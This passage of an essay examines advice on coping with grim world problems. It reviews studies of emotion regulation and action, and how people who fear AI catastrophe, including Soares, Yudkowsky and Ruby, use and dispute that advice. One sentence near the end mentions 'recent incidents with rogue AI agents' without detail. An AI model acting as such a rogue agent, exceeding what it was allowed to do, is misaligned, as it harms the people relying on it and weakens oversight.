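A commenter on the essay argued instead that the whole point of attaching the grim-o-meter to the world is to spur people to act on that scale. Sadness that leads to no further action, such as that of someone who already gives all they can to charity, only makes the world a little sadder. This is a good reason for people who can do no more to detach, but for most people, who could do more, the case for detaching depends on whether feeling grim would make them do it.

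Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, studied 1,552 people who had voted for Hillary Clinton. They asked about reappraisal (thinking about a situation differently so that it feels less bad) and about actions such as protesting, donating and volunteering. In all six samples, people who reappraised more took or planned less action, with an average correlation of −0.21. When the researchers went back to 145 people in January 2017 and asked what they had done since, the correlation was weaker (−0.09) and was not distinguishable from zero in their main analysis.

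Later research found the same pattern. The University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress* describes a study in which people who reinterpreted political news or avoided thinking about it felt better but were less likely to act. Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar (2026), in *Political Is Personal*, followed 1,188 people through five surveys during the 2024 election. Those who managed their emotions successfully had greater well-being but weaker intentions to act.

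Such correlations might only mean that people who care less about politics find it easier both to calm down and to stay at home. Ford and colleagues therefore ran two experiments. They showed Clinton voters a news clip about Donald Trump's first 100 days as president, and told a random half to reappraise what they saw and the others to let themselves feel whatever they felt.

| Experiment | Instruction | Participants | Negative emotion (1 to 7) | Planned political action (0 to 88) |
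|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reappraise | 151 | 3.71 | 16.54 |
| First | Feel naturally | 154 | 4.22 | 14.94 |
| Second | Reappraise | 148 | 3.93 | 16.93 |
| Second | Feel naturally | 147 | 4.43 | 16.55 |

Reappraisal made people feel better, but they did not plan to take less action. They planned slightly more, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Ford and colleagues still think that reappraisal reduced action indirectly, because it lowered negative emotion and people with less negative emotion planned less. They suggest that something else cancelled this out, perhaps irritation at being told how to feel, but they did not measure it. The negative emotion also may not have caused the planned action, since people who care a lot about politics may both feel worse after the clip and plan to do more.

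The reappraisals that the researchers suggested included thinking that the presidency would look like "a blip" in 20 years, or that Trump was trying to protect the country. People who adopt these thoughts change their assessment as well as their mood, which is close to what Soares calls tolerification. If this kind of reappraisal does reduce action, that is evidence for his earlier claim that explaining things away weakens the will to act. It is much weaker evidence about people who still think the situation is terrible and decide to enjoy their evening.

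Experiments on climate change come closer to this case, and some measure real work. In *Identifying coping strategies that regulate negative climate emotions without reducing pro-environmental behavior*, Dreissigacker, Michal and colleagues (2026) upset 313 people with a film and randomly assigned them to look for meaning in the situation, accept their feelings, or distract themselves. Participants could then put time and effort into a task that helped the environment. All three methods made people feel better, and distraction improved their mood the most. But those who had looked for meaning were more likely to do the task than either of the other groups, even after the researchers allowed for how bad people still felt.

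Every participant used one of the three methods, so the experiment can't show whether looking for meaning kept effort up or the other methods reduced it. The picnic is a kind of distraction and resolve is closer to meaning, so the result suggests that people who go on the picnic and neglect the resolve may do less. People who still felt worse after coping were also more likely to do the task, which gives some support for staying upset.

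In *Experimental Tests of an Affective Pathway to Pro-Environmental Intentions* (2026), psychologists in Salzburg tested whether making people feel worse leads them to do more. In eight studies with 819 people in total, reading about the devastating effects of climate change increased negative feelings but not intentions to help. The researchers then showed 135 people a three-minute film about either climate change or nature in general. They asked some to reflect on what it meant for their lives and others to watch with detachment, concentrating on its colour and sound. Those who reflected felt worse, but their intentions were no stronger.

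The participants were mostly students who saw the material once, and only 23 people watched the climate film in a detached way, so the last experiment could easily have missed a small effect. A separate paper, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification*, reports some evidence that "doom and gloom" descriptions of climate change increased people's motivation to make an effort.

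Perhaps the most encouraging results for Soares come from people who already act. In a study by Hennemann and colleagues, 75 climate activists reported much more environmental behaviour than the other 199 participants. The activists reduced their bad feelings by reappraisal about as well as the others did, although they found it slightly harder. Across the whole sample, how well people calmed themselves was not significantly linked to how much they did for the environment. Kovacs (2024) likewise found, in American and European samples, that people with strong emotions about the climate were more likely to act than unemotional people and also tended to do more to manage their emotions.

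Most of these studies measured what people did or intended within an hour or so of an upsetting film or text. Soares wants people to relax so they can recharge and keep working, and any benefit would take much longer to appear. Feeling grim for an afternoon might well lead someone to make an extra donation, but Hennemann and colleagues warn that activists are at particular risk of emotional exhaustion because the climate crisis doesn't end.

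## How people worried about AI catastrophe have used and disputed the advice

People who fear a catastrophe from AI also face a danger with no clear end, and some of them have turned to these essays for help. Neither essay mentions AI, though "Detach the grim-o-meter" comes closest when Soares writes that "civilization careens towards self-destruction". But the advice suits people who work on existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its future potential. The stakes include everyone alive and everyone who might live later, so an attached grim-o-meter would stay at its maximum. They may never know whether their work made a difference, and even a very productive researcher does only a small part of what is needed.

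Soares was pessimistic about AI before he wrote the essays. In 2014, the Financial Times paraphrased him as saying there was only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, later recalled that Soares put humanity's chances in double digits for a while after a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, then lowered them again when the political situation worsened. Soares therefore probably thought the odds were better when he wrote his advice than he does now.

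### Dying with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, announced on LessWrong that its new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was a joke, but he did think humanity was almost certain to die because it would not learn to control advanced AI in time. He wrote that people facing such odds may struggle to stay motivated, since doubling the chance of survival takes it only "from 0% to 0%". He suggested a goal they could reach, helping humanity die with slightly more dignity, and measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival.

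Yudkowsky counts each doubling of the odds of survival (the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it doesn't) as one bit of dignity. Someone who raises the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% gains one bit, and so does someone who raises it from 50% to 67%. This gives people in a nearly hopeless position something to achieve. But going from 50% to 67% adds about 17 times as much to the chance of survival, so the measure is better for keeping up morale than for deciding how hard to work. Yudkowsky seems to know this. He said he fought hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%, burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard.

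*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a summary on LessWrong, lists three options for people who lose heart because they think nothing they do will make survival likely. They can change their psychology, their beliefs or their goals. The writer thinks changing one's psychology would be ideal but very hard, and reads Yudkowsky as changing the goal instead. Soares does ask readers to change their psychology. He would call changing their beliefs just to feel better tolerification, and Yudkowsky rejects that too. Yudkowsky warns against assuming that a plan will work because everyone is dead otherwise, which he calls "stepping sideways out of a mentally uncomfortable world". He says people who do this once tend to do it again, until they are making plans for a world that barely resembles the real one.

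The LessWrong user AI_WAIFU replied that, whatever the odds, this goal was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a future worth having, and thought the post would push others into "ineffective doomerism". Jeffrey Ladish made a similar complaint more calmly in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He was willing to assume that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but found Yudkowsky's framing "demotivating and depressing". He preferred to "play to your outs", which in card games means playing for the cards that could still win.

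Nobody in this dispute wanted to stop work. Yudkowsky said that accepting death without a fight would not improve the odds of survival, and so would not be dignified. The two sides disagreed about which goal would keep people motivated, and the answer probably varies from person to person. Bensinger liked both Yudkowsky's post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality, and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation. He advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them.

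### Whether feelings should match reality

Bensinger compared the dispute to the contrast between "Detach the Grim-o-Meter" and "Try to Feel the Emotions that Match Reality". He thought each was good advice for some people in some situations, but that people could take either too far, especially if they didn't know the other was an option.

There is a good case for trying to match one's emotions to reality. Emotions direct attention, and parents who believe AI may kill their children but feel nothing about it may go on living as though they didn't believe it. Some emotions also help people act together. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that despair and general anxiety make people passive, while anger and moral outrage lead them to rally others against a threat. The commenter admitted that outrage also makes people more tribal and less objective.

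The case for detaching rests partly on Soares's point that no mood can track stakes this large. In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, quotes another argument, by a writer called Valentine. Valentine says that the body's emergency response is for dangers that require action within minutes, so people whose hearts are pounding over something years away are not perceiving reality accurately. If Valentine is right, people who want their feelings to match reality should calm down too. But this argument applies only to alarm. Grief is not an emergency response, and it may be a fitting reaction to a loss that is still years off.

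Ruby defends grief of this kind in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025). Ruby's earlier *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022) gave brief advice after Yudkowsky's post and some impressive new AI results had alarmed many people. The longer guide is about living with the expectation that everyone you love will die within a decade or two. Ruby compares this to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone has the illness, including Ruby's infant daughter.

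Much of Ruby's guide resembles Soares's advice. Ruby refuses to adopt a more comforting belief, but recommends sleep, play, hobbies and time with family, partly because people need these to work well. Ruby also thinks that people can tolerate almost any emotion and can enjoy a good meal while feeling sad, and that the sadness is more likely to recede if they don't fight it.

Ruby and Soares disagree about whether a bad world is a reason to feel bad. Soares thinks the state of the world is a poor reason to feel grim all afternoon. Ruby thinks people should change their feelings by making their beliefs truer or by changing the world, not by looking away in a way that makes them worse at dealing with the problem. In the companion piece, Ruby writes more explicitly that "it feels appropriate to feel bad" about the state of the world, and mostly wants to stop feeling bad only if the world improves.

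Ruby also expects to spend too much time looking at the danger, and accepts some personal harm because nearly everyone else looks too little. This is the least convincing part of the guide, because extra time spent looking doesn't make up for other people's neglect unless it leads to action. Soares would ask whether the grimness helps with the work, and most of the time it probably doesn't. In practice, though, the two may behave much alike. Soares expects to feel pain when he looks at the problem, and Ruby lets the pain fade in its own time, so both could still enjoy a picnic.

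### Deciding to stay sane

In December 2025, Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, explained how he copes with his beliefs about the end of the world. As an author, he considers going mad as the world ends a cliché, and he doesn't want to write himself into it. He remembers that the end of the world is not about him. He also simply decides to stay sane. He illustrates how such a decision can work with getting out of bed, which he does by picturing himself getting up and letting the picture turn into movement. He treats the picture as a plan, not a prediction he has talked himself into. Similarly, he avoids planning to have a breakdown, which people may be doing when they keep telling themselves that one would be natural.

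Soares had criticised the same cliché ten years earlier, using his example of the film detective. Yudkowsky also treats a past mistake much as Soares recommends. He spent his teenage years trying to speed up the development of self-improving AI, then worked out what he had done wrong, changed his policies, and saw no need to dramatise his regret. His decision to stay sane fits less well with Soares's view that people only partly control their minds and change through practice and surroundings. But Yudkowsky calls sanity a skill, has practised his methods until he hardly notices them, and thinks almost nobody else could copy them.

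Raymond Arnold, who had asked Soares to write the post, had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about existential risk and found it useful to hear that he could choose not to be. Another reader thought drama was the wrong problem to focus on, because people who hoped to leave a mark on the world may not know what a sane response would be if the world is going to end. Someone replied with "Stay still, die quietly" as a plan to use until they thought of a better one, but that doesn't help anyone decide what to do with the time they have.

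An AI safety researcher had no plans to go insane but was "pretty anxious about everyone dying". The researcher had been reading *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, before bed and sleeping badly, but didn't connect the two until a girlfriend suggested it. The researcher slept well again without the book. Nothing in Yudkowsky's post seemed directly helpful with this, but a change of surroundings helped, as Soares would have suggested.

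*Feelings about the end of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes crying after reading AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and compares thinking about the future to the vertigo of walking over a glass bridge. One reader of Ruby's guide had panic attacks for months after illness and AI news made death feel close. Another LessWrong user envied a wife who, as far as the user knew, had never heard of these ideas, and suggested that anyone who wasn't going to work on the problem should consider leaving the site. By 2023 there was enough advice for a compilation, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, which sorts posts by whether they focus on wellbeing or determination. These accounts come from people who chose to write, so they can't show how common such distress is among people who work on AI safety, or whether Soares's advice relieves it.

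Some people may need different advice. One reader thought *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, because it put all its effort into explaining doom slightly differently in the hope of feeling better. Ruby had warned of such fixations and recommended exposure and response prevention, a therapy in which people face what they fear, in this case painful thoughts of doom, without their usual rituals. The reader suggested the opposite, spending a few minutes privately making the best case that the chance of doom is close to zero. Soares's "what if" exercise is closer to Ruby's version, and people who already imagine the worst all day probably don't need to practise it.

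### How Soares lives with his own assessment

Soares became much better known in September 2025, when he and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Jon Bateman, who interviewed him for the Carnegie Endowment's podcast, Soares argues that AI has put humanity on a path to extinction unless countries quickly agree to a binding freeze on most advanced AI research. *Feature interview* (2025), from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, reports that Soares thinks it a good bet that someone born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school.

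A year later, Soares gave better than even odds that humanity has less than ten years left. Gioino (2026) reported, in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, that he also hadn't added to this American retirement account for ten years. This fits the essays, since he is acting on what he believes, and someone who doesn't expect to reach old age has less reason to save for it. But his odds leave a chance that humanity lasts, in which case he would want the money. Readers who copied him because they trusted his estimate would be taking the same risk with less thought.

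Soares still tells people that they aren't in a story, but he now draws a different lesson from it. In 2015 he meant that they could relax between tasks. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) argues that people aren't watching science fiction and must act on the warning signs at once. The two lessons are compatible, since in a film somebody usually saves the world whatever the audience does. Soares also still dislikes cynicism. He told Raskin, in *Interview with Nate Soares*, that he sticks to older science fiction because popular media is far too cynical.

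Governments are unlikely to agree to the freeze Soares is campaigning for unless many people demand it, and people may be more likely to demand it if they are frightened. Soares can consistently want people to feel alarmed when they think about AI and still enjoy their weekends, but it is harder to say whether a movement can keep up its pressure that way.

### If the assessment is wrong

Many people think there is no such catastrophe to cope with. *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) is an interview with Kaplan about why he rejects the doomers' case, what can be concluded from recent incidents with rogue AI agents, and what he sees as the real risks. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) responds to a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who resigned with a warning that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.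 Gilman joked that it was time to buy better wine. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had backed the warning and put the odds of extinction this decade above 10%. Gilman agreed with another critic that this number seemed to have no basis.

Some readers of the advice on coping had similar doubts. One reader of Ruby's guide had never understood how anyone could put the chance of doom above 80%, because the event has no precedent, no physical law predicts it, and experts disagree widely. A computer science graduate who commented on *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* questioned the premise that makes such methods necessary. Bensinger himself wrote in 2022 that most people working full-time on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, gave much lower odds of doom than Yudkowsky did.

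The critics have a good point about precise numbers, but uncertainty doesn't make the danger small. Hubinger's 10% estimate is far below Soares's, but it would still be an excellent reason to work on the problem, so the advice doesn't depend on doom being likely.

If the critics are right that the danger is negligible, detaching one's mood would still help people suffer less over their mistake. But refusing to tolerify could make the mistake harder to correct. It is comforting to think that AI won't kill everyone, and readers who have learned to distrust comforting thoughts might dismiss Kaplan's arguments for that reason alone.

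Pessimism can be comforting too. Ruby notices a temptation to become surer of doom, because uncertainty is hard to bear and bad news may hurt less when there is little hope left. Ruby adds that depression makes predictions bleaker. So people can also tolerify by deciding that everyone is going to die, and they should recheck that conclusion as carefully as a cheerful one. They can't recheck it if they simply took it from someone else. One critic of Yudkowsky complained that many people don't expect to reach 40 because of his reasoning and their deference to him. The first advice in *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* was to form your own view of the danger, which makes sense to do before learning to cope with it.
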